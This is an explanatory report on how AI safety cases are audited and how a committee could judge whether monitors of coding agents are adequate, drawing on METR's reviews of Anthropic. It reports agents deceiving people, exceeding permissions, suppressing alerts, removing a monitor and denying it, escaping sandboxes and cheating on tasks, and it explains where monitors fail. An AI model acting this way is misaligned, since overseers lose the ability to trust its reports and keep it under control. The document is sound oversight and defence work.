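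OpenAI's pause in September, after an assumption in its safety case failed, shows why such conditions are useful. The company's guidelines now also call for training to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

Cases also go out of date without any single event invalidating them. Besides the regular Risk Reports, Anthropic's policy requires a separate analysis within 30 days if the company decides that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks than any it has already analysed in public. These updates can change the conclusion. Anthropic's first report under the policy, in February, did not treat the contractors' platforms as a source of risk, although the filters there were off at the time. In August, the company corrected this and said that the discovery made other unknown problems more likely. Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic ran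 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the company also downgraded its February verdict. The August report did not cover Opus 5, which Anthropic released after the coverage date.

OpenAI has proposed that the timing of updates to the written argument depend on models' abilities instead of the calendar. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, describes the plan by Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Companies would have to show that their safeguards are adequate each time their models are about to pass an agreed threshold. The test at the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

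This would require a new argument at about the time the old one was becoming unreliable. The thresholds are hard to choose. OpenAI favours combining perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. If the other tests also missed those improvements, a coding agent could become much more capable without triggering a new safety case.

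## Checks by internal auditors and outside reviewers

The people who write a safety case usually want it accepted, so someone else has to check it. A check can address three questions, and a good answer to one doesn't answer the others.

| Question | What a checker could do at the engineer's company | What a good answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company follow its procedure? | Compare the monitor's records with the computing logs to see whether it reviewed every session | Whether the monitor notices harmful changes |
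| Does the oversight method work? | Plant new kinds of harmful change and count the misses | Whether the remaining misses are tolerable |
| Is the remaining risk acceptable? | Estimate how many harmful changes reach customers and what damage they do | Who is entitled to accept that risk for the customers |

A reviewer can often tell from records alone whether a company followed its own procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* provides for a third party to review, about once a year, whether the company followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer doesn't judge the results, so Anthropic could pass even if its monitors missed half of all attempted sabotage.

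The policy requires outside review of a Risk Report's substance only in some circumstances, which depend on how capable the models are. Otherwise, Anthropic or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose to request a review. Zvi notes that the Trust did not request one for the August report and thinks it should at least do so next time.

### Internal audit and the three lines

Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, has argued that AI companies should adopt the three-lines model, a scheme from the Institute of Internal Auditors that many large companies already use. It divides the work as follows:

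1. **First line.** Managers and staff whose work creates the risk also have to control it. At the engineer's company, they run the coding agents and the monitor.
2. **Second line.** Risk and compliance staff set standards and challenge the first line, for example by requiring a monthly test with planted changes. They report to management.
3. **Third line.** Internal auditors check the other two and report to the board, usually through its audit committee. They don't design or run safeguards, so they never have to judge their own work.

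Suppose the second line reports that the monitor caught 270 of 300 planted changes. An internal auditor would ask who chose the changes, plant some of a different kind, and check whether anyone had switched the monitor off between tests. The auditor could then take bad results to the directors without first persuading the executive who wants to keep using the agent.

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett adds that internal auditors could receive reports from whistleblowers. He accepts that audits slow work down, that senior managers may gain influence over the auditors, and that auditors help only if they can recognise an ineffective safeguard. That last condition is probably the hardest to meet for oversight methods. An auditor trained in finance can confirm that a test took place but may not notice that all 300 planted changes used the same trick.

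Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team does some of this work and has written internal reviews of the company's sabotage reports. But internal criticisms of a Risk Report go to executives before the board, so the arrangement is closer to a second line than to internal audit.

### METR's first review of Anthropic

METR's work with Anthropic provides a detailed public record of what outside reviewers can and can't find out. The work began in August 2025 with the pilot sabotage report, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a small team received the unredacted draft, the internal review, sample data from alignment tests, and the evidence behind an earlier decision about Opus 4's autonomy.

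METR then sent Anthropic an assurance checklist of the assumptions on which METR's judgement would depend, and asked the company to confirm or explain each one. One assumption was that training had never penalised the model for writing about deception or reward hacking in its chain of thought. METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. It managed only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies.

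Anthropic first answered the checklist by saying that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The correction was important because such pressure can teach a model to leave misconduct out of its reasoning, as Google's accidental training run later showed.

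METR's main objection concerned the same weakness. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not hide a deceptive motive for long without planning in writing how to do so. METR thought that training could make the model stay silent about a motive almost by instinct, without needing a written plan. METR considered testing Anthropic's monitors on examples of misbehaviour that METR had collected, but the examples did not match what the monitors looked for, so METR saw evidence of the monitors' accuracy but did not measure it.

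An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. Anthropic addressed many of METR's points, and the published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues. METR agreed that the risk was low. Anthropic checked the review for confidential information before publication and made no changes.

### The March 2026 review

In February 2026, METR began reviewing Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again received the unredacted report and a draft of the internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions.

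This time METR's main doubt was about the sensitivity of Anthropic's alignment assessment, meaning how likely it was to reveal misalignment if there was any. The assessment had found no evidence of dangerous goals. How reassuring that is depends on the assessment's miss rate. If a sound model always passes,

chance of misalignment after a pass = (prior chance × miss rate) / (prior chance × miss rate + 1 − prior chance)

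Suppose the chance beforehand was 5%. If the assessment misses 10% of misaligned models, a pass lowers the chance to about 0.5%. If it misses 70%, a pass lowers it only to about 3.6%. (These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real miss rate.)

METR had reasons to think the miss rate might be high. The assessment had missed some of Opus 4.6's misbehaviour, and METR thought it might have missed more serious faults too. The model also cheated in 19 runs of METR's own tasks, compared with 5 for its predecessor, although METR had not tested or checked the two models in the same way. METR expected the model to recognise many of Anthropic's staged scenarios as artificial, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how this affected the model's behaviour. METR was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment.

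The review also showed that Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Code, its coding agent, covered only 10% of activity. METR recommended raising this to nearly 100%. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* later reported that the company had extended monitoring to most internal use of frontier agents. Anthropic made this change after the summer's security incidents, so the review may not have been the reason.

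After Anthropic revised its report in early March, METR removed two significant and six minor issues from its review but kept its objection about sensitivity. METR dropped a few other objections because of private explanations that readers of the public report can't check. It published reviews of both versions, and METR (2026) recommends starting with the review of the version it first received, because that review shows what Anthropic had argued before METR's criticisms.

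METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer who judges a model before release will not have that evidence.

### The May 2026 review

METR next examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. In it, Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Most of its autonomy tests had become too easy for new models, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. For METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR a confidential document with the survey questions, an internal review and some results of its monitoring for faster research.

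The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%. Staff could also see from the title and introduction that Anthropic would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a dangerous level, which may have encouraged cautious employees to play down its abilities.

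Five of the 16 participants at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted only those five, and four of them then chose "unlikely". The fifth never directly answered the question, but Anthropic reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. METR saw summaries of the conversations and found no sign of strong pressure.

METR also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation. If AI ran every experiment and people just chose the direction, research could still speed up enormously.

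In its summary of the original review, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's report but found that the report did not adequately support it. METR based its agreement on its own tests and on the absence of credible public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence. A director who read only that METR agreed about the risk would not learn that METR found Anthropic's argument inadequate.

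METR expected Anthropic to correct the count of survey answers, and withdrew one significant and one minor issue in a second version of the review. The other problems with the survey remained.

### The Frontier Risk Report

These reviews started from arguments that Anthropic had written, but for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR made its own assessment of the AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought, and shared confidential information about how staff used and monitored AI.

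METR asked whether internal agents could start a rogue deployment, a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made a rogue deployment very hard to remove. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

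Agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish hard tasks, or to appear to have finished them. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took an egregious action to gain long-term power.

In the most direct test of oversight, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misaligned model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that models at the time would find it very hard to do the same because they needed written reasoning for hard tasks. That conclusion was reasonable in the spring but is less secure now, since UK AISI has found that newer models can do much more reasoning without writing it down. METR also expected more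 robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they could decide which of their confidential information it included. Until they approved that information, they could leave the project without public notice, so readers can't tell whether another company took part and withdrew. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It says it stands by its conclusions despite these compromises.

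### More access, more redactions

Anthropic gave METR more data between August and October 2026 for a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July had been low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration. Rapid progress without full automation, a possibility METR had raised in May, had become a much more pressing concern.

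Readers can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. However, METR was able to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

| METR's work | Company's control over publication | What the company changed or removed |
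|---|---|---|
| 2025 pilot | Review for confidential information | Nothing |
| March 2026 review | Redactions and a general veto | METR reworded one minor issue |
| May 2026 review | Redactions and a general veto | Nothing |
| Frontier Risk Report | Redactions and silent exit, but no approval of the report | Some supporting details |
| November 2026 assessment | Redactions, which METR could disclose | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

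Anthropic now has less formal power over METR's conclusions, but its redactions have increased along with METR's access. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is a real safety concern, but the secrecy also benefits Anthropic commercially, and outsiders can't judge which reason mattered more.

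### What became of the promise of employee-level access

On 12 September, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access" to Anthropic's systems, according to The Tribune's *Must slow the pace down* (2026). The evaluators would verify that the company followed its safety measures, report on incidents, and assess models' alignment during training.

A month later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the details. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space, and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material, or the models' architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings,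 and METR may publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what it covers.

Excluding architecture could matter for oversight. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR's confidence in reading chains of thought depended partly on architectural information, which showed that the models could not do long step-by-step reasoning without writing it out.

Only METR has this level of access so far. Anthropic is developing two lower tiers, and evaluators in the lowest need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in that tier while it reviews the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

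In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) confirmed in November that the work had begun and proposed that legislation require embedded evaluators. Anthropic has begun to keep its promise, but it is too early to know whether the access will be permanent. METR's November findings came from a separate study that began earlier, according to McCandlish.

OpenAI's chief executive made a similar pledge in September. On 16 November, the company signed agreements with four assessors for a first phase. Zvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement gives them less access than employees have and appears to retreat from the pledge.

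### Money and dependence on access

A company that pays its reviewer can hire a different one after an unfavourable report. METR avoids this by relying on donations and refusing payment for its evaluations. But METR says AI companies have given it access and tokens (free use of their models), which it also uses for its own research. Without access, METR could not do this kind of review.

METR acknowledges that it offered the silent exit and was slow to contest redactions in the Frontier Risk Report partly because it needs good relationships with the companies. Donations can't solve that problem, and neither can Anthropic's rule that evaluators must not own its shares. The companies also choose their own reviewers, so a strict reviewer risks not being invited back.

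Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the White House accord does not define auditors' independence, so two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. One of her concerns is that an evaluator might review safeguards it helped to design. She proposes minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, and independent review of the assessors' work. Desai heads Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance, so it would probably gain from rules that favour accredited auditors. Her point about evaluators reviewing their own designs is still sound, and it follows the same principle as the third line in Schuett's model.

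Such rules would still let the company control access. Laws that guaranteed access, as Amodei proposes for embedded evaluators, would better protect reviewers who criticize the company, especially if someone other than the company appointed them.

### Too few people who can do the work

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag, in *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and compares it unfavourably with the large resident teams that examine big banks. His company sells security services, so he may have an interest in more outside testing. Still, six people can't read most of what Anthropic's staff and agents produce, so what they choose to examine will matter a great deal.

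Outside reviewers also lack some of the expertise they need. In its May review, METR did not investigate whether progress in AI research is a good early warning of dangerous research in other fields, because it lacked expertise in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Specialists could fill that gap, but one such group, SecureBio, has much less access than METR and less freedom to publish.

To use reviewers' time well, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or disprove them and report publicly. The engineer's company might claim that its monitor catches 90% of edits that give an agent new access, and evaluators would test this by planting such edits themselves. The company might leave out claims it can't support, so evaluators would need the right to add some.

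Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have prevented July's attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose earlier in development. Apollo has a stake in this kind of work, since it had been preparing to become an embedded evaluator and has since become one of OpenAI's assessors. But the attack does support its argument, because it came from models OpenAI was still testing.

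### Keeping secrets and publishing evidence

Every outsider with access is another possible source of leaks. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from the spring. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models. In May, other attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it calls both incidents near-misses and has spent more on security since.

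METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This reduces the risk of leaks but also leaves fewer colleagues to spot mistakes in an assessment. In the 2025 pilot, METR first limited the material to a small team and later got permission to discuss it with the rest of its core staff.

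Outside testing can also be dangerous. The incidents Anthropic disclosed over the summer took place in other organisations' test environments. Anthropic now asks everyone who tests its unreleased models with weaker cybersecurity safeguards to commit to a set of precautions.

METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let assessors publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access. Readers who see a redaction notice know that evidence is missing, but they still can't check the conclusion. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* goes further and sets out what evidence the public needs, including evidence on whether a company's training might have suppressed signs of worse misalignment.

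Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that auditing is the right approach yet. Financial auditors can apply settled rules, but there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Cotra therefore worries that it is too early to talk of verification. She wants evidence about risk to be public so that researchers can develop standards without relying on private judgement.

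Her objection has less force when an auditor is checking whether a company followed its own procedure. The auditor can confidentially confirm that a monitor ran on every session, and the public loses little by not seeing the logs. Informed reviewers may reasonably disagree about whether the monitor works and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A company could help by publishing the design and results of its monitor tests while withholding training methods and details that would help someone evade the monitor. If even those results stay secret, outsiders can do little more than decide how much to trust the reviewer.

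## How a committee could judge whether oversight is adequate

A committee inside the company can see monitor tests that outsiders can't, and it can order new ones, so it is well placed to judge whether oversight is adequate if it knows what to ask for. No published standard lists what that should be. Research on AI ethics boards and US guidance for banks cover some of it, but a company has to work out the rest from the evidence on how monitors fail. Any full procedure is therefore still a proposal.

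### Who sits on the committee and what it can do

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes the choices a company faces when it sets up a group to promote the company's ethical behaviour. The paper covers AI risks in general, so its options need some adapting for a committee that judges oversight methods.

| Choice | Options and advice from Schuett and colleagues | For an oversight committee (inference) |
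|---|---|---|
| Remit | Advise directors, oversee releases, support risk assessments, review risk management, hear whistleblowers | One question: are the checks on this model good enough for this use, until a stated date? |
| Members | Technical, ethical and legal expertise; most existing boards have 10 to 20 members | Five to seven, at least two of whom have built or tested monitors |
| Independence | Indirect funding; no removal over the substance of a decision | Nobody whose pay depends on the launch |
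| Technical staff | Money for outside experts and support staff | A few engineers who can run their own tests |
| Auditors | Internal audit and outside reviewers are probably the most objective sources | Auditors report to the committee before management sees a draft |
| Power | Binding decisions work better, but many companies would resist them | Delay or restrict a model; only the full board can overrule, with written reasons |

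At each stage of a model's development, OpenAI already asks whether all the protections together are sufficient for what the model can do and access, which is close to the committee's remit. To make the committee independent, the company could also borrow Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers of its Risk Reports, which exclude people with a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone who works there.

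If a committee has no power to delay a company's plans, the company can go ahead without it. In 2022 Axon, which makes Tasers, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting its ethics board. Nine of the eleven members resigned, which effectively ended the board. Resigning in public can embarrass a company, but members who have resigned can't use that pressure again.

Voting rules also matter. Schuett and colleagues warn that requiring a very large majority or a very high quorum may leave a board unable to adopt some decisions, and so bias it toward inaction. When an oversight committee does not act, the company usually proceeds with the model. The company can reverse this default by giving every approval an end date, so that a model loses its access unless the committee votes to renew it.

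Someone also needs the job of taking access away. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) applied safety methods from industries such as aviation to a typical AI company, reconstructed from public documents. It found a named role that could put a model into temporary use before an audit had finished, but no named role that could withdraw it. It notes that such a role may exist without the public knowing. A committee could have the power to withdraw a model, but it should not be responsible for emergency stops, because it may take days to meet and an agent can do damage in minutes. For emergencies, it can decide beforehand who may stop an agent and check that they can do it in time.

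### Effective challenge

Banks have dealt with a similar problem for longer. They use quantitative models to estimate such things as how many borrowers will default, and the people who build a model usually want the bank to adopt it. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* recommends "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by people with enough expertise to find a model's faults, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get the necessary changes made.

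At the engineer's company, a monitoring specialist who reports to the head of research has expertise but not independence. A lawyer on the board is independent but may not be able to tell a weak test from a demanding one. An outside tester could have both expertise and independence but no power to change anything. The main argument for giving the committee its own technical staff is that it can then combine their expertise with its members' independence and authority.

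The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and a bank that departs from it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. Three agencies issued it in April 2026. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, withdrew the 2011 version. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing, although they plan to ask for information about how banks use them. It therefore doesn't require any bank to apply effective challenge to a coding agent. The guidance has never covered AI companies, but they can still adopt effective challenge on its merits.

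Two other parts of the guidance fit AI oversight well. Banks should generally validate a model before they first use it. If an urgent need makes that impossible, they should explain the model's limitations to the people concerned and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. They should also assess models together, because several can fail at once if they rely on the same data or assumptions.

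The Federal Reserve adds that the quality of a validation depends on its rigour, not on how the company is organised. A company could set up an independent committee that never finds a problem. A simple check is to ask which decisions the committee's challenges changed in the past year. If they changed none, directors should want to know whether every proposal was sound or the challenges were ineffective.

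### Where models act and what each check should catch

A committee could begin its review by listing every place where the company's models can act. For the engineer's company, the list would include the customer software, the release scripts, the computing cluster and the code that trains and tests later models.

The monitoring system belongs on the list too. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, an OpenAI agent suppressed security alerts on 3 October because it thought they were covered by an instruction not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. Three days later, another agent removed a safety monitor while copying code, then wrongly denied it. OpenAI did not class either incident among its most severe, but both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards and had read routine coding instructions as permission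 to weaken them.

The committee also needs to know which activity goes unmonitored. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reports that OpenAI monitors about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. Even with coverage that good, a company whose agents take a million actions a day would leave a thousand of them unmonitored. Those actions would be much more worrying if they all came from one sensitive project than if they were scattered at random.

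Next, the committee asks which failure each check should catch. UK AISI distinguishes between mistakes, unauthorised actions and strategies that nobody approved, and few checks are good at finding all three.

| Check | Failure it should catch | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | The agent reaches systems outside its task | A gap in the network rules |
| Monitor that reads actions | Forbidden steps, such as editing an access list | Harmful steps that look like normal work |
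| Monitor that reads reasoning | A written plan to get around a rule | Agents that write little |
| Human code review | Faults in design or access rights | Reviewers who rely on the agent's explanation |
| Random audit of finished work | Faults that recur | A fault that occurs once |

This exercise can expose checks that can't be tested because nobody can name the failure they should catch. It can also expose serious failures that no check covers, and the company can find these gaps in oversight without running any tests.

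Carlucci and colleagues describe a weakness in human review. An agent usually submits its code with an explanation, and a reviewer who reads the explanation tends to confirm the agent's stated intention instead of judging the code independently. The researchers expect this to happen to careful reviewers as well as hurried ones, but they worked from public documents and could not measure the effect. As an easy precaution, the engineer could review everything in the 6,000-line change that affects access rights before opening the agent's summary.

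### Miss rates under demanding tests

For each check, the committee asks how often the check misses the failure in a test that makes it hard to spot. At a minimum, the test should use the model the company wants to deploy. Carlucci and colleagues point out that a model upgrade changes an agent's behaviour overnight, while the monitor is still calibrated to the previous model. A committee that reviews monitors every quarter could miss this mismatch for months.

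Recent figures suggest that a monitor's performance can vary greatly between models. UK AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alert in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Its rate of undetected escapes was therefore more than three times what validating the monitor on one of those earlier models would have suggested.

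A committee should still ask what the 45% is a percentage of. UK AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the figure leaves out the runs in which the model refused, which were 64% of the total. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs:

(1 − 0.64) × 0.45 ≈ 0.16

The committee should judge a monitor by the larger number, which measures how well it performs once a model tries to escape. The smaller number also depends on how often the model tries, which could change with its next round of training. The monitor did catch nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps, so the company could reasonably work on removing the easy ways to escape.

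The committee also needs some evidence from ordinary work, because models may behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, describes an OpenAI study of how often six models wrote down this suspicion. Depending on the model, they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real coding sessions OpenAI examined.

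### Checks that fail together

A company may have five checks that all miss the same kind of harmful action. The committee should therefore ask for a test that runs every check on the same set of harmful actions, and ask how many of those actions got past all the checks.

Giving a monitor more evidence can make it miss more violations. In another simulation by UK AISI, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and, according to Exame, 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI's system card does not explain why, or give the number of records. The written reasoning may have made the violations seem reasonable to the monitor. UK AISI also warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. At the time, OpenAI had asked the institute to use only OpenAI's models to process the full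 reasoning, which UK AISI says made its evaluations less effective.

This result conflicts with OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability*, which found that monitors did better with access to the chain of thought. Both results can be true for different monitors and tasks. A committee can't settle the question in general, but it can ask the company to test its own monitor with and without that access.

Checks can also weaken together over time. Carlucci and colleagues describe how this could happen at a company where the same people set the agents' permissions, the monitor's thresholds and the rules for code review. Those people keep granting exceptions to the permissions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave the review rules unchanged as the volume of code grows. Each decision is sensible at the time, but all are made under the same pressure to work faster, so every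 check loosens.

A slower version of this can occur in the code itself. Agents write tests and documentation, which later agents and reviewers use to judge what is normal. If the agents have a consistent blind spot, it gradually becomes part of the tests. Carlucci and colleagues have not shown that either process is happening, and they say that only the companies have the data to find out. They suggest tracking the number and age of permission exceptions, the amount of agent-written code relative to the number of reviewers, and the quality of a sample of reviews. A committee could ask for all of these measures every month.

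### Alerts, reviewers and time

A monitor's alerts are useful only if somebody can act on them. Help Net Security reported in June that automated filters at Anthropic chose roughly thirty summaries of agent activity a week for people to read. Thirty may be enough if few cases deserve a person's attention. The committee could check by having its staff read a sample of what the filters discarded.

A committee should separately ask how much time passes between a harmful action and the agent stopping, and ask for drills that measure it. When OpenAI's monitoring caught a model on the live internet in September, the run did not stop automatically as expected, and people were unsure whether they should stop it. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. Almost all of the delay came after the alert,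 so a committee that asked only about the monitor's speed would have been reassured. OpenAI can now end a job much faster with Control Room.

Finally, before deciding, the committee writes down what would make it reverse its decision, because members will find it harder to explain away a number they have already agreed on.

### A worked decision

Suppose 400 researchers at the engineer's company use an AI agent, and the head of research wants to replace the model behind it with a more capable one. (All the figures for this company are invented.) The new model finishes research tasks in two thirds of the time. In a two-week trial, it set off half as many alerts as the old one but wrote down much less of its reasoning. The company has two monitors. The first reads reasoning and actions, and the second, from another developer, reads only actions. The company validated both on the old model.

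Real proposals can look much like this. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many serious misalignment flags as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. In a separate test with reasoning of moderate length, GPT-6 Astra followed instructions to change what it wrote in its chain of thought 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of GPT-6 Astra's successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning.

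The committee has already set two limits on the share of harmful actions that both monitors miss. The limit is 4% where the agent can change the code for training, testing or monitoring, and 15% where the agent works in an isolated environment and a person checks its results before anyone uses them. The 95% upper confidence bound on the share missed must be within the limit, so that a company can't pass by getting lucky on a small test.

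The committee asks for:

- a list of everything the new model could change;
- a retest with 300 harmful actions by the new model, half of them without written reasoning, of kinds that the monitoring team has not seen;
- the full record of every action that both monitors missed;
- expected alerts per day, and a timed drill for stopping an agent.

The list shows that the agent could edit the monitors' settings. In the drills, staff usually stopped the agent within 20 minutes, but one attempt took two hours because the engineer on call waited for the head of research to agree. The monitoring team ran the retest twice, using more sensitive settings the second time.

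| | Old model | New model, same settings | New model, sensitive settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor missed | 15 of 300 | 66 of 300 | 45 of 300 |
| Second monitor missed | 60 of 300 | 90 of 300 | 60 of 300 |
| Both missed | 6 (2%) | 33 (11%) | 18 (6%) |
| Upper limit for both | about 4% | about 14% | about 9% |
| Alerts a day with all 400 users | 80 | 40 | 240 |

With the same settings, harmful actions get past both monitors more than five times as often as before. If the monitors' errors were independent, both would have missed about 20 of the new model's actions (22% × 30% × 300), but both missed 33. The committee's staff read those 33 actions and find that most had no written reasoning and resembled routine maintenance.

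The new model writes less for the first monitor to flag, so the drop from 80 alerts to 40 doesn't establish the head of research's claim that the model behaves better.

The request could reasonably be approved in full, because nobody has seen the new model cause harm and it would speed up all of the company's work, including safety research. However, the model exceeds the 4% limit on either setting, and at present it could switch off the monitors. On the sensitive setting, it would also produce 240 alerts a day, and the six people who review them can handle 150.

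Delaying the model altogether would be safer in the short term, because the company built its monitors for a different model and doesn't know how often this one will attempt something harmful. But a complete delay would keep the company from learning how the model behaves in ordinary work, and the results meet the 15% limit for isolated work.

The committee therefore restricts the model. For 30 days, 100 researchers can use it in an isolated environment, with no way to change training, testing or monitoring code, while the monitors run on the sensitive settings. The monitors should produce about 60 alerts a day from the new model. The other 300 researchers keep the old model, which adds another 60 alerts a day and leaves the reviewers with some spare capacity. Engineers on call can now stop any job without asking the research department. The committee delays wider access until the two monitors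 together miss no more than 6 of 300 new harmful actions.

If the model attempted something harmful once a day, the monitors would still miss about two attempts a month, and the company would depend on the isolation to contain them. OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment in July, so a committee with less confidence in its own sandbox would have good reason to choose the delay. The decision should state this dependence so that the security team knows which safeguard now matters most.

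The committee also lists what would bring the matter back:

| Event | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The company changes the model or a monitor, or gives the agent a new tool | Access ends until a retest |
| An agent alters, disables or silences a monitor | Access ends the same day |
| Both monitors miss more than 30 of 300 actions in a monthly test | The committee meets within a week |
| Alerts exceed 150 a day for three days | The company reduces the number of users |
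| The share of sessions with no written reasoning rises by a quarter | The team retests the monitors on such sessions |
| 30 days pass | Access ends unless the committee renews it |

The second trigger would have applied to both of OpenAI's October incidents, even though neither agent seems to have caused serious harm.

### Objections to relying on a committee

Committee members may not be able to follow the evidence. Schuett and colleagues expect that most members of an ethics board would lack the specific expertise to review risk management, and that a part-time board might not have the time. They also note that a company can bury important information in long documents, deliberately or not. Technical staff only partly solve this serious problem, because the members then depend on them.

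Many useful questions don't require much technical knowledge. A member with a background in law or finance can ask who chose the 300 actions, whether the monitoring team had seen them before, and what the 33 missed ones had in common. Members can also read a few of the missed cases. If nobody can explain to them why a monitor is good enough, withholding approval is a legitimate use of their power to delay.

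The committee's decision is harder when the evidence comes from AI. Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate research, safety analyses should carefully consider whether models have manipulated much of the key evidence. The committee could therefore reject any monitor test that the new model helped write or score.

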